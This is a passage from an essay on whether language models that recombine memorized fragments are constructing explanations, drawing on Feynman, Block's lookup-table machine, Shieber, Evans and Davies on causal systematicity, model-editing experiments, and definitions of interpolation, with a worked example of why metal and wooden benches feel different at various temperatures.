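# Whether recombining memorized explanation fragments counts as constructing an explanation

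## What is the difference between reciting an explanation and constructing one?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. People now ask such programs to explain things, such as why bread rises or why a piece of code fails, and the programs can produce an explanation in more than one way. Recitation means reproducing a stored explanation with at most superficial changes. Construction means working out which considerations bear on the case at hand and how they connect. Recombination falls between the two and means joining fragments that were stored separately, such as phrases, facts, causal links or steps of reasoning. The dispute is mostly about recombination. Some people regard it as recitation with smaller pieces, while others think construction consists of choosing and joining the right pieces.

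Teachers met this problem long before language models existed. In *The Problem of Teaching Physics in Latin America*, a speech in Rio de Janeiro, the physicist Richard Feynman (1963) described asking advanced students for Brewster's law. Under this law, light that reflects off a surface at a particular angle is completely polarized, meaning that its electric field swings in one direction only. The tangent of that angle equals the material's index of refraction, which measures how strongly the material bends light. For water, the index is about 1.33 and the angle is about 53 degrees. The students recited the law immediately. Feynman then told them to look at the sunlight reflecting off the bay and asked what would happen if he turned a sheet of polaroid, which passes only light polarized in one direction, in front of his eye. Nobody knew. When they tried it, the reflections grew brighter and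 dimmer, and the students cried out in surprise.

*Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman* (Feynman, 1997) retells the story at greater length, with the questions in a different order. Both versions are one man's recollections of his own classroom, not measurements, but they agree on the main point, and the book adds the diagnosis that the students did not know "a medium with an index" meant a material such as water. In the speech, Feynman had compared the students to the index of a book, where one can look up "Brewster's Law" but not "sun reflecting on bay".

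On that diagnosis, though, the students may have lacked only another memorized fragment. A student who had also learned by heart that water is a medium with an index might have used that to apply the law to the bay. Feynman's complaint does not settle whether that student would have been reciting, because he objected to teaching that contained nothing but memorization, not to memorization itself. He thought it good, if not essential, to know by heart that 7 × 8 = 56.

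### The charge against language models

Bender, Gebru and colleagues made a similar complaint about language models in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They described a model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms it has observed", guided by probabilities of how the forms combine and "without any reference to meaning". Their main example came from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Given a short prompt about a Russian mercenary group, it continued in question-and-answer form with a detailed biography of the group's leader.

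The argument behind the charge starts from human conversation. People find a text coherent because they recognize the beliefs and intentions of whoever produced it, relying on background that both sides know they share. They do this even when the author is absent, by building a partial picture of who the author is. According to the argument, a language model produces text without any intention to communicate and without a model of the world or of the reader's state of mind, because its training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Readers therefore supply the coherence they find in the text.

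In *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), an interviewer put to Emily Bender the objection that models write sentences nobody has written before. She answered that the word "stochastic" already covers this, because it means random, but according to a probability distribution, so a model is "parroting things back, but not verbatim". New wording cannot refute this charge, because the charge is that models recombine text, and it treats recombination as close to recitation.

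The argument from intention does not show that a language model only recites, either. Feynman's students recited even though they intended to answer him, and a system with no intentions might still choose its pieces according to what the case requires. The charge that a language model has no model of the world does bear on construction, but it rests on a premise about what a program can learn from text alone. Judging that premise requires knowing roughly how these programs work.

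### How a model produces text

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "The metal bench feels", the model might assign a high probability to the token "cold" and almost none to "seven". The software running the model then picks either the likeliest token or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities. It adds that token to the text and runs the model again on the result. A three-paragraph explanation takes several hundred of these rounds.

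The probabilities come from a neural network, which is made of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a number called its weight. A unit multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds them up and passes on a result. In the usual design, the transformer, each layer also moves information between tokens, so the network can link the word "it" to the noun it stands for. During training, the network is shown text, and the weights are adjusted a little each time to make the token that came next more probable. The trained model keeps the weights but not the text, and it has no database to search for an answer unless someone connects it to a search tool.

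Language models do store some training passages word for word in their weights, as Millière and Buckner (2026) note in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the philosophical debates. They add that this capacity is limited and that models demonstrably produce text that was absent from their training data. That ability separates language models from the machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, which holds a conversation by looking up finished replies in a giant store of all possible exchanges.

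Prediction is also only the first stage of training. Developers then train the model on example questions with good answers, and later on people's rankings of its responses. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model trained to predict the next token only predicts tokens, and so cannot reason. The inference leaves out the later training, and a system's training goal is not a full description of what the system does. Millière and Buckner conclude that one often has to study the trained model itself, because the training conditions do not settle what it can do.

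A model that predicts one token at a time could be reciting an explanation, recombining memorized fragments or constructing an explanation, so next-token prediction does not establish which of these it is doing. In the middle of a physics answer, the right next word can come from a stored copy of the answer or from an internal process that has determined which way the heat flows. A person typing an answer also produces it one word at a time, and could be doing any of the three.

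### Three senses of "explanation"

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "explanation." Potochnik's *Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a spoonful of salt that settles at the bottom of a beaker of water instead of dissolving. We can say that a solubility graph explains this, that a chemist explained it to her audience, or that the solution's saturation explains it. The graph is an explanation in the sense of a text, if "text" includes diagrams and equations. The chemist's explanation is an act directed at someone. The saturation is the cause, and it would have kept the salt from dissolving even if nobody had ever described it.

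Potochnik takes these senses from Craver (2014), in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, but disagrees with him about which comes first. Craver puts the causes first and holds that a text explains only to the extent that it describes them correctly. In his example, a neuroscience teacher tells a class that black holes inside the cell produce nerve impulses. The students understand the lecture and repeat it in the exam, so the teacher has communicated successfully, but the explanation is false. Potochnik agrees that an explanation must fit the world, but argues that what counts as a good one also depends on who is asking. Vampire bats that hunted successfully regurgitate blood to feed hungry companions. Someone who wonders why bats share food needs to know how cooperation evolved, while someone who wonders why they regurgitate blood needs to know about their anatomy. The same event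 therefore supplies two explananda (facts to be explained).

Suppose a teacher reads aloud a good textbook's passage on why salt stops dissolving. The text is correct, it describes the actual causes, and the class understands it. This involves an explanation in every one of Potochnik's senses, but the teacher has constructed none of its content. Whether someone constructs an explanation depends on how the content came about, and a person can construct one silently and alone, with no text. So accepting that people get explanations from language models daily does not require accepting that the models construct any. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* holds that there is no communicative act behind a model's text, but accepting that view does not settle whether models construct explanations either.

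Craver also recognizes a mental sense of explanation, which comes closer. He ties it to an ability. For example, a person who understands the nerve impulse can say how it would change if the ion concentrations or the shape of the cell were different. Feynman's question about the bay and a question about two benches both test this kind of ability.

### Why a metal bench feels colder than a wooden one

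On a cold morning a metal bench feels colder than the wooden bench next to it, although both have stood outside all night and a thermometer gives the same reading for each. The usual explanation has three fragments:

- the two benches have equal temperatures;
- skin senses heat flow, and is a poor thermometer for the object it touches;
- metal carries heat faster than wood.

Together, the fragments explain why the metal bench feels colder. The hand is warmer than either bench, so it loses heat to both. The metal takes heat away faster, so the skin cools more.

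Two of the fragments are rough. According to Ho (2017), in *Material recognition based on thermal cues*, a review of how people tell materials apart by touch, the receptors respond to changes in the temperature of the skin, which the heat flow brings about. The third fragment can mislead. Marín (2006), in *Thermal Physics Concepts*, discusses a multiple-choice test in which a student notices that a metal ruler feels colder than a wooden one, and the approved answer is that metal conducts energy away from the hand more rapidly. Marín's objection is that this points students to thermal conductivity, when the quantity that matters is effusivity:

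e = √(kρc)

Here k is the conductivity, ρ the density and c the specific heat. To cool a hand, a material has to carry heat away from the surface and absorb it without warming up much. Ho lists almost the same conductivity for acrylic and foam (0.20 and 0.19 watts per metre per kelvin), but their effusivities are 590 and 220 J m⁻² K⁻¹ s⁻½, and foam feels less cold than acrylic.

With effusivity one can calculate the temperature at the surface where hand and bench meet. Treat both as thick slabs in perfect contact. The heat that each slab gives up or takes in at the surface is proportional to its effusivity times the change in its surface temperature, and what one loses the other gains:

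e₁(T₁ − T) = e₂(T − T₂)

Solving for the contact temperature T gives

T = (e₁T₁ + e₂T₂) / (e₁ + e₂)

This is an average of the two starting temperatures, weighted by each material's effusivity. Effusivity is roughly 1,200 for skin (Ho gives 1,170), 13,000 for steel and 400 for wood. With skin at 33 °C and the benches at 10 °C, the steel bench gives (13,000 × 10 + 1,200 × 33) / 14,200, or about 12 °C. The wooden bench gives (400 × 10 + 1,200 × 33) / 1,600, or about 27 °C.

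The exact figures are unreliable. Stainless steel has an effusivity nearer 7,200, which would give 13 °C, and pine at the upper end of its range would give about 25 °C. By Ho's estimate, one can treat the skin as a thick slab only for about the first three seconds of contact. The formula also treats the skin as lifeless material in perfect contact with the bench, but real skin cools more gradually, and by less, because blood keeps warming it and the two surfaces never touch everywhere. These errors don't change which bench cools the skin more, and the explanation depends only on that.

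### The same benches in a sauna

Suppose the two benches are in a sauna at 80 °C. With skin at 33 °C, the formula now gives about 76 °C for steel and 45 °C for wood. A bather's skin would be warmer, and at 40 °C the results are 77 °C and 50 °C. The steel feels much hotter than the wood and would burn the bather. The sentence "Metal feels colder than wood" worked on the cold morning but is false here.

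| Temperature of both benches | Contact with steel | Contact with wood | Comparison by touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 12 °C | 27 °C | steel feels colder |
| 33 °C | 33 °C | 33 °C | no difference |
| 80 °C | 76 °C | 45 °C | steel feels hotter |

All three fragments remain true in every row, since the benches have equal temperatures, skin senses heat flow, and metal carries heat faster. A little algebra shows that steel always brings the surface of the skin about 92 percent of the way from its starting temperature to the bench's, and wood about 25 percent. Only the direction changes, depending on whether the bench is colder or warmer than the skin. The memorized sentence leaves out that comparison because nobody needs to make it on cold mornings.

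One way to answer the sauna question is to recite that metal feels colder because it conducts heat away from the skin. This applies a correct law to the wrong case. Someone else might combine the fragments incorrectly, reasoning that the benches are equally hot, skin senses heat flow, and metal carries heat faster, so the metal draws more heat out of the hand and feels cooler even in the sauna. Each premise is true, but the person has assumed without checking that heat flows out of the hand, as it does when the benches are colder than the hand. Feynman met a student who did much the same. At an oral exam, the student worked out how far a sheet of material with a given index displaces a ray of light passing through it. Feynman then asked what would happen to the image of an object on the table if one looked at it through a glass book and tilted the book. The student said the image would turn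 by twice the angle, which is a rule for mirrors. He did not see that the calculation he had just done applied to the glass book.

The remaining way is to join the pieces as the case requires. In the sauna, the bench is hotter than the hand, so heat flows into the hand, and metal feels hotter because it delivers that heat faster. This answer is recombination because all its pieces were already available on the cold morning. It is also construction if the answerer worked out the direction of the flow by considering the sauna. An answer can be both because recombination refers to where the pieces came from, while construction refers to how somebody chose and connected them.

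A correct answer does not show whether it was recited or constructed, because the reversed case is already in print. In *Steel and Wood at Zero Celsius*, a short page of the online physics reference HyperPhysics, Nave notes that at 100 °C the steel will feel hotter than the wood. *Cold and heavy*, a paper on why cold objects seem heavier, even mentions that hot metal feels burning hot in a sauna whereas wood does not. A student or a model that had stored either passage could recite the right answer about the second pair of benches as easily as about the first.

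If the benches are in a room at 20 °C and the hand has just come out of cold water with its skin at 15 °C, the contact temperatures are about 20 °C for steel and 16 °C for wood, so the metal feels *warmer*. Someone who has memorized "colder at room temperature, hotter in a sauna" will get this wrong, while someone who first asks whether the bench is warmer than the skin will get it right without needing any new fact about metal or wood. But "first compare the bench with the skin" can also be memorized. It is an explanatory template, a stored pattern with open places for the two temperatures, and people who agree about everything else in the example can still disagree about whether filling it in counts as constructing an explanation.

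## Does it matter whether answers are stored whole or in pieces?

Someone could answer every question about the two benches correctly by memorizing a separate answer for each case, such as the cold morning, the sauna, or the hand just out of cold water. A store that pairs each possible question with a finished answer is a lookup table. Answering from one is pure recitation, because all the considerations were combined before anyone asked the question. If recombination is only recitation with smaller pieces, then cutting the finished answers into reusable parts should make no important difference.

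### Block's machine

The best-known lookup table is the conversation machine in Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block devised it to argue against a definition of intelligence that grew out of the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Under this definition, a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of typed remarks. "Intelligent" here means having thought or reason at all, not being clever.

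Block points out that people can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite, though enormous. In principle, a very large team could go through them all and keep the ones in which one party makes sense throughout. To make the replies consistent, the team might write whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would have said. The machine then only has to search the stored conversations. When the judge types sentence A, the machine picks at random a conversation that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence.

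This machine has a sensible reply to everything, so the definition counts it as intelligent. Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

Block argues that a machine's intelligence can be its own, in response to the objection that every machine owes its abilities to its programmers. If his machine makes a clever pun in a conversation, one of its programmers thought of that pun for that exact conversation and deserves the credit. If engineers instead built a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems, its puns would be its own, just as our intelligence is our own even though our parents worked hard to develop it.

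Block also describes a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves onto the other board. He plays first in one game and second in the other. We would stop thinking he was a genius once we learned how he did it. Block's principle is that a performance is a misleading sign of the performer's intelligence to the degree that it merely echoes another system's intelligence.

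The principle is about evidence. The man at the two boards might be a strong player who wanted an easy evening, so his copied moves aren't evidence of how well he plays. An answer also doesn't have to be borrowed from somebody else to be a recitation. A person who works out the sauna answer on Monday and repeats it from memory on Friday is reciting her own answer. Block similarly argues in a note that his machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it instead of programmers, because what it does between question and answer would be just as elementary. So we can use the pun to decide whom to credit, but to find out whether a system recites, we have to look at what happens after the question arrives.

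*Behaviorism and Psychologism* (Ben-Yami, 2005) denies that we have to ask about inner processes at all. It argues that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behavior, and that the example even supports a version of behaviorism. If so, enough questioning should reveal any lookup table. But Block's table has, by design, a sensible reply to every remark that fits into an hour's conversation. Questions could reveal it only where a sensible reply depends on something besides the typed text, such as this week's news, and Block had already answered that a castaway who knows nothing of the last twenty-five years can still be intelligent. The table's programmers could have fixed any other flaw by writing a better reply. Ben-Yami's objection works better against tables with gaps, which are the only kind anyone could build.

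### Could such a table exist?

George Miller and two colleagues had estimated that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. Block supposed, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them also make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, so the number of strings is

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

which is far more than the number of particles in the universe.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, turned this size into a defense of the test. If the judge's side of a conversation carries n bits of information, there are about 2ⁿ different things the judge could have said, and a table needs an entry for each. A store of S bits can therefore cover at most

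n = log₂ S

bits of conversation. Shieber gave the table as much room as he could, allowing one bit for every cell of space about 10⁻³⁵ meters across, the smallest scale at which physicists think anything could be stored. That gives the whole universe about 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounded up to 10²⁰⁰. The logarithm of this is roughly 670. English carries about one bit per character, so a table that filled the universe would run out after about 670 characters, or 140 words, which is less than a minute of talk. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the table would last for only about 800 words.

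*There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) puts the limit for a store the size of the universe at 36.6 seconds, or about 27 seconds after allowing for the time signals need to cross the store. For a table one mile in radius, holding a trillion bits per cubic centimeter, the limit would be 5.6 seconds.

A judge hears only a tiny sample of the possible conversations, and a small table could hold a sample of that size. Shieber's earlier paper addresses this problem statistically. Suppose the judge draws k test conversations at random and the machine replies sensibly in at least three quarters of them. If the machine could handle fewer than half of *all* possible conversations, the chance of this result is below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. A long run of good answers to unpredictable questions is therefore very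 strong evidence that nobody stored the answers whole.

Block had anticipated the complaint about size. He was attacking a definition of what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample refutes a definition, even if nobody could build it. He added that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, so the tapes could fit inside a head there. Shieber rejects this second argument because, under current physics, a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, however finely matter divides. But he grants Block's main point, that the machine is conceptually possible.

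Block and Shieber can both be right. Block shows that sensible answers do not amount to intelligence, and Shieber shows that, in our universe, a system that gives a wide enough range of sensible answers cannot be looking them up whole in a table. Shieber's result is more useful for a language model that explains whatever people ask about, because it means the model cannot have stored every explanation whole. The model could still have done so for a narrow subject, since a hundred explanations about benches, at a hundred words each, would fit into a pamphlet. It could also store pieces of explanations, which take up far less room.

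### Making the table smaller

Block admits that his machine could be much smaller. The list of complete conversations is highly repetitive, because every conversation with the same first ten sentences includes its own copy of them. In another version, the programmers store each shared beginning once by arranging the conversations as a tree that branches wherever the judge could say something different. If they also write only one reply for each point, only the judge's fifty sentences vary, and the number of complete conversations drops from 10¹⁵⁰⁰ to (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰. Block considers the tree no more intelligent than the list.

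Block also suggested that the judge could be limited to the 850 words of Basic English, and that the machine could use just a few trees and some tricks from ELIZA. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and replying with a stock question. Block thought that many such tricks might reduce the memory load without making the machine any smarter. They would only postpone the explosion in size, because the machine is meant to "substitute memory for intelligence".

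Whether that is true depends on the trick. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) gives an example in *On the Claim That a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test*. Early in the conversation the judge says, "My name is Pradeep", and warns that a question about it will follow. A full table needs separate enormous branches for Pradeep, Fred, Michio, and so on, all alike except for the name. A programmer would merge them by having the program store the name in a labeled location, called a register, and copy it from there whenever a reply needed it.

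The tree and the register both compress the table, so the saving in space can't be what separates them. They differ in what they share. When the tree stores a beginning once, it shares text that was already identical in every conversation with that beginning. Changing a reply there changes the answer to one question at one point in the conversation. The register is a small example of common causal structure, meaning one internal state that contributes to many different answers, so that changing it changes them all. If someone replaces "Pradeep" with "Fred" in the register halfway through a conversation, every later reply that uses the name changes too.

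A register does not make a program intelligent, and McDermott regards the chatbots that use registers as trivial and easy to expose. But he worries that "one man's tricks are another man's trade". If any programming technique may count as a trick, any program that passed the test, however sophisticated, would count as Block's table with some tricks applied. He therefore insists that people who argue from the table stick to the full one, which he estimates would need a number of entries more than 17,000 digits long.

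McDermott also works in the opposite direction, starting with a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind well enough to be intelligent. He assumes for the sake of argument that such a program is possible. It has to run for only an hour, so it can pass through only finitely many states. A programmer can then turn it into a lookup table through small steps, none of which changes any reply. One such step is loop unrolling, which replaces a loop with several written-out copies of the instruction it repeats. McDermott sees no plausible point at which the intelligence would vanish, so he thinks nobody is entitled to dismiss the finished table.

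These steps remove the causal structure that replies have in common, whether or not intelligence survives them. In McDermott's example of loop unrolling, an instruction that appeared once in the program appears four times afterwards, so a programmer who wanted to change what it does would have to edit four places instead of one. By the end, every reply has its own entry, and someone could change any of them without affecting the rest. The replies stay the same throughout while the structure they share gradually disappears, so storing answers whole and storing them in pieces are two ends of a scale. The difference shows when the system learns or loses something, or when someone alters part of it.

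### A hundred sentences from twenty words

The British philosopher Gareth Evans used this in 1981 to answer a question from W. V. Quine about language. Speakers follow rules that they can rarely state, and philosophers call this knowledge "tacit" to distinguish it from ordinary knowledge, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* explains. Quine had asked how anyone could tell which rules a speaker tacitly follows when several sets of rules fit everything the speaker says.

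Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine to form 100 sentences. The names include "a" for John and "b" for Harry, and the predicates include "F" for bald and "G" for happy. One can describe what the sentences mean by listing all 100 meanings, or by giving each of the twenty words a meaning and saying how a name and a predicate combine. Both descriptions assign the same meaning to every sentence.

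Evans proposed that they nevertheless describe different speakers. One speaker has 100 separate dispositions, each of which lets her understand one sentence. The other has twenty, one for each word, which combine. Asking them what the sentences mean wouldn't distinguish them, since they agree on all 100. But if both meet a new name, the speaker with twenty dispositions only has to learn whom it refers to in order to understand ten new sentences, while the other has to learn each sentence separately. If an injury destroys what the speaker with twenty dispositions knows about "a", the name for John, she loses all ten sentences about him. The speaker with 100 dispositions could lose "John is bald" and keep "John is happy".

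These patterns are evidence of the difference but do not define it. An injury could, by bad luck, destroy exactly the ten sentences about John in a speaker who had stored them separately. The speakers differ in the physical states behind their dispositions. Wright (1986), in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project*, concludes that on Evans's view a satisfactory theory of meaning has to fit the causal structure of those states, which are presumably brain states.

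Martin Davies made this into an explicit condition, which Budding (2025) sets out and applies to language models in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* Some groups of inputs and outputs share a pattern, such as the ten sentences with "a", which all say something about John. Davies calls the process behind them causally systematic *relative to that pattern* if a single mechanism inside the system plays a part in all ten. An experimenter who can alter the mechanism can test this directly, because altering it should change all ten outputs. In a system that memorized each pair separately, altering one pair changes only that one.

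The condition is relative to a pattern, so a system can meet it for names and fail it for predicates. This makes the scale between whole answers and pieces more exact.

### A hundred explanations

The same construction works for explanations if ten materials, such as steel, wood, acrylic and foam, replace the names, and ten settings, such as a cold morning and a sauna, replace the predicates. Each of the 100 pairings needs an explanation of why that material feels as it does in that setting. One person has memorized all 100 explanations. Another has memorized a fragment for each material, about how strongly it heats or cools the skin, and a fragment for each setting, about how much warmer or colder things there are than the hand.

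| What happens | 100 stored explanations | 10 materials and 10 settings |
|---|---|---|
| The person learns how glass handles heat | no new explanations until the person memorizes them | ten new explanations |
| The person forgets how steel handles heat | the ten steel explanations can survive | all ten steel explanations fail |
| The person wrongly comes to believe that steel insulates | the ten steel explanations can stay as they were | all ten steel explanations change |
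| Questions now also vary by ten conditions of the hand | 1,000 explanations to store | 30 fragments to store |

A mistake the second person makes about steel affects everything she says about steel, and so does a correction, so she is clearly doing something other than reciting in smaller portions. In contrast, what Feynman's students in Rio knew about Brewster's law affected their answers about the law but not their answers about light reflected off the bay.

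But the second person may still get the explanations wrong. In Evans's language, a name and a predicate always combine in the same simple way. Materials and settings do not combine so simply, as one can see by rearranging the formula for contact temperature:

T = T_skin + w × (T_bench − T_skin)

Here w is how far the material moves the skin's temperature toward the bench's, as a fraction of the difference between them. It was about 0.92 for steel and 0.25 for wood. With the skin's temperature fixed, ten values of w and ten bench temperatures are enough to produce all 100 contact temperatures, if one *multiplies* w by the temperature difference.

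Someone might add instead. She has learned that steel contributes a certain amount of coldness and a sauna a certain amount of heat, and she sums the two. Her steel bench comes out colder than her wooden bench by the same amount in every setting, because the setting's contribution is the same for both benches and cancels out. She can never reach the conclusion that steel feels hotter in the sauna. When one multiplies, the difference between the benches is

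(w_steel − w_wood) × (T_bench − T_skin)

and this changes sign as soon as the bench is warmer than the skin.

The person who adds passes every test of learning and loss for her materials and settings. Her twenty fragments have common causal structure, but she joins them without regard to the case. So common structure among the fragments is not enough for construction. The step that joins them also matters, and we can ask Davies's question about that step too. Does a single comparison between bench and hand contribute to all 100 explanations, or has the person memorized its result for each setting?

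### What a language model does with one fact

Davies doubted that neural networks could meet his conditions. Besides causal systematicity, he required that a system's inputs and outputs stand for something, which is easy to grant for text. He also required that all inputs about the same thing share a physical property that sends them to the same mechanism. In a neural network, the pattern of activity for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two patterns may not share such a property.

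Budding replies that this requirement is too strict. A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She argues that similarity can replace the identical property Davies required, as long as it leads the network to process related inputs in the same way.

Her evidence that it does comes from a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early language model. They first looked for where the model stores a fact such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They disturbed the activity inside the network until it no longer produced the right city, then restored the original activity bit by bit to see which parts brought the answer back. Certain parts of the middle layers mattered most. They then changed the weights in one of those layers so that the model continued "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome".

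The model's answers to other wordings of the question mostly changed too, while its answers about other things mostly stayed the same. Budding also describes an edit that made the model place the tower in Berlin, after which it wrote that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. If the model had stored whole answers in a table, changing one entry would not have changed its answer of Paris to the reworded questions. This is good evidence that GPT-J's answers about the tower depend on something they share.

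Budding calls the evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over to paraphrases and some spilled into unrelated answers, possibly because the same units in a network serve several functions. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits elsewhere worked about as well as edits at the places the tracing identified. This makes it harder to say where the shared state is. It also suggests a weaker reading, that editing one spot can *override* many answers whether or not they had a common source before. GPT-J is also far less capable than current models, although Budding thinks it reasonable to expect that newer ones have such structure too.

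The experiment is also limited as evidence about explanations, because it didn't require the model to join two fragments differently in different cases. The Eiffel Tower's location is a single fragment, and a paraphrased question can be answered with the same one. The Brandenburg Gate answer required something else the model had stored about Berlin, but a strong association between Berlin and its best-known landmark would be enough to produce it.

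Editing a fact about heat would be a harder test. If researchers edited a model to treat steel as having the same thermal properties as wood, it should stop predicting that a steel bench feels colder than a wooden one on a cold morning and hotter in a sauna. A model that had stored the two answers separately might change only one. If both changed, the edit would show only that they depend on the same fact about steel. To test whether they also depend on the same comparison between the bench and the hand, researchers would have to find and alter the circuit, or chain of internal steps, that makes the comparison.

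## Do language models interpolate among stored patterns, and what follows if they do?

Sceptics often say that a language model "only interpolates", meaning that it answers a new question by its position among cases stored from training. A network might produce a new answer this way without joining any separate facts. People measure the question's position in at least four ways, and the sceptics' claim can be true under one and false under another.

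### A curve between known points

The oldest way is to draw a line. If the value is y₀ at x₀ and y₁ at x₁, a straight line between the two points gives

y = y₀ + (y₁ − y₀)(x − x₀) / (x₁ − x₀)

Suppose someone has memorized that touching a steel bench brings the skin to 12 °C when the bench is at 10 °C, and to 76 °C when it is at 80 °C. For a wooden bench at the same two temperatures, she has memorized 27 °C and 45 °C. If she interpolates linearly for benches at 45 °C, she gets 44 °C for steel and 36 °C for wood, both correct to the nearest degree. Her lines for the two materials cross at 33 °C, the temperature of the skin before contact, so she would also correctly say that steel and wooden benches at that temperature feel the same, even though she has never memorized such a case or compared a bench's temperature with a hand's.

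She succeeds because she stored numbers and because the true relation happens to be a straight line. Someone who had memorized only the words "colder" for 10 °C and "hotter" for 80 °C, and who answered from the nearer case, would switch from "colder" to "hotter" at 45 °C instead of 33 °C. At 40 °C, he would wrongly say that the steel bench feels colder. Both people interpolate between the same two occasions, so we can't judge how good an answer will be just from knowing that it was interpolated. Neither person has explained anything yet, because the lines give the temperature of the skin but no reason for it.

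### Inside the convex hull

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, use a geometric definition. A new case counts as interpolation if it falls inside the convex hull of the training cases, which is the set of all points

x = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λ_N x_N

where the weights λ are never negative and add up to 1. With a single measurement per case, the hull is the range from the smallest training value to the largest. With two, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points on a chart.

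A new case is likely to fall inside the convex hull of the training cases when there are few measurements, but very unlikely to when there are many. With 100 training cases, a new case from the same source has a 2 in 101 chance of being the highest or lowest on any one measurement. To lie inside the hull, it must stay within the training cases' range on *every* measurement. If there are 100 independent measurements, the chance of that is (99/101)¹⁰⁰, or about 14 percent, and with 1,000 it is about 2 in a billion. The chance of lying inside the hull is lower still, because the hull leaves out the corners of the box that the ranges form.

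More training data does little to bring new points inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues cite a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull goes to zero unless the number of training points exceeds about 2^(d/2)/d. For d = 100, that is about 11 trillion points, and even a color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions.

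Balestriero and colleagues tested whether a trained network rearranges its inputs so that new cases fall inside the hull of the training data. They used a network that turns each photograph into 512 numbers, picked some of those numbers at random, and counted how many test photographs fell inside the hull of a million training photographs. The share was 90 percent with 10 numbers, 26 percent with 20 and 1 percent with 30. Since networks classify such photographs well anyway, the researchers concluded that the hull is a poor guide to how well a model generalizes. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that generalizing in high dimensions requires extrapolation in this sense, even when the new cases come from the same source as the old ones.

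Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometry but thinks it was applied in the wrong space. Two nerve cells might respond most strongly to different positions along a track. Along the track, any position between two known ones is inside their hull. But if we plot one cell's response against the other's, the track becomes a curve, and the positions in between no longer lie on the straight line joining the known ones. A network's many numbers may likewise trace out a shape with only a few dimensions.

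To test this, he compressed the activity of 128 units in small image classifiers into a few numbers and reconstructed it from them. Four to eight numbers were enough to preserve the classifiers' accuracy, and in that compressed space nearly all the test images fell inside the hull. With sixteen numbers, only about half did, which let him compare images inside and outside the hull. Being inside made little difference. A test image close to a training image was likely to be labeled correctly even if it lay outside the hull, and a distant one was more likely to be mislabeled even if it lay inside.

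His classifiers were small and sorted only handwritten digits and simple photographs. Still, the same test images can be outside the hull in one description and inside it in another, with no change in what the network does. The hull therefore can't support the charge that models only interpolate, because almost every new question counts as extrapolation when we describe it in full detail, and almost none does when we compress the description enough.

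### Close to the training cases

Millière and Buckner instead define interpolation by how closely a new case resembles the training data. A model interpolates when the case is sufficiently similar to its training examples "under an appropriate notion of similarity", and extrapolates when there are few or no similar examples. The more sophisticated sceptical position, in their view, is that models can produce new text but become unreliable when they extrapolate. Sceptics cite evidence that a superficial change to a task can make performance collapse.

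The definition can be made into a number by choosing a similarity measure and counting the training cases that score above some threshold. Everything then depends on the measure. One simple choice is the share of distinct words that two questions have in common:

similarity = words in both / words in either

The question "Does a metal bench feel colder than a wooden bench in a sauna?" shares 8 of 13 distinct words with "Does a metal bench feel colder than a wooden bench on a winter morning?", which gives a similarity of 0.62. It shares 2 of 23 with "Why do steel spoons fresh from boiling water burn the lips more than wooden ones?", which gives 0.09. But the spoon question is closer in causal structure, because heat flows into the body from both the sauna bench and the spoon. On the winter morning heat flows out of the body, so the similar wording is misleading.

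A system that compares questions by their wording will answer the sauna question from the winter one and get it wrong, while a system that compares them by the direction of heat flow will answer from the spoon case and get it right. Both rely on similarity to familiar cases, but the second has to work out which way the heat flows before it can tell which case the sauna resembles, and that is most of what a person does when constructing the explanation. So a model could interpolate in Millière and Buckner's sense and still construct an explanation. Evidence that the model compares questions by their wording would count against its doing so.

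### A weighted sum over the training examples

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, seems to offer the sceptic a proof. A kernel machine stores training examples and compares each new question with all of them, using a similarity function called a kernel. Its answer is a weighted sum of the results. Domingos showed that a network's answer can always take a similar form:

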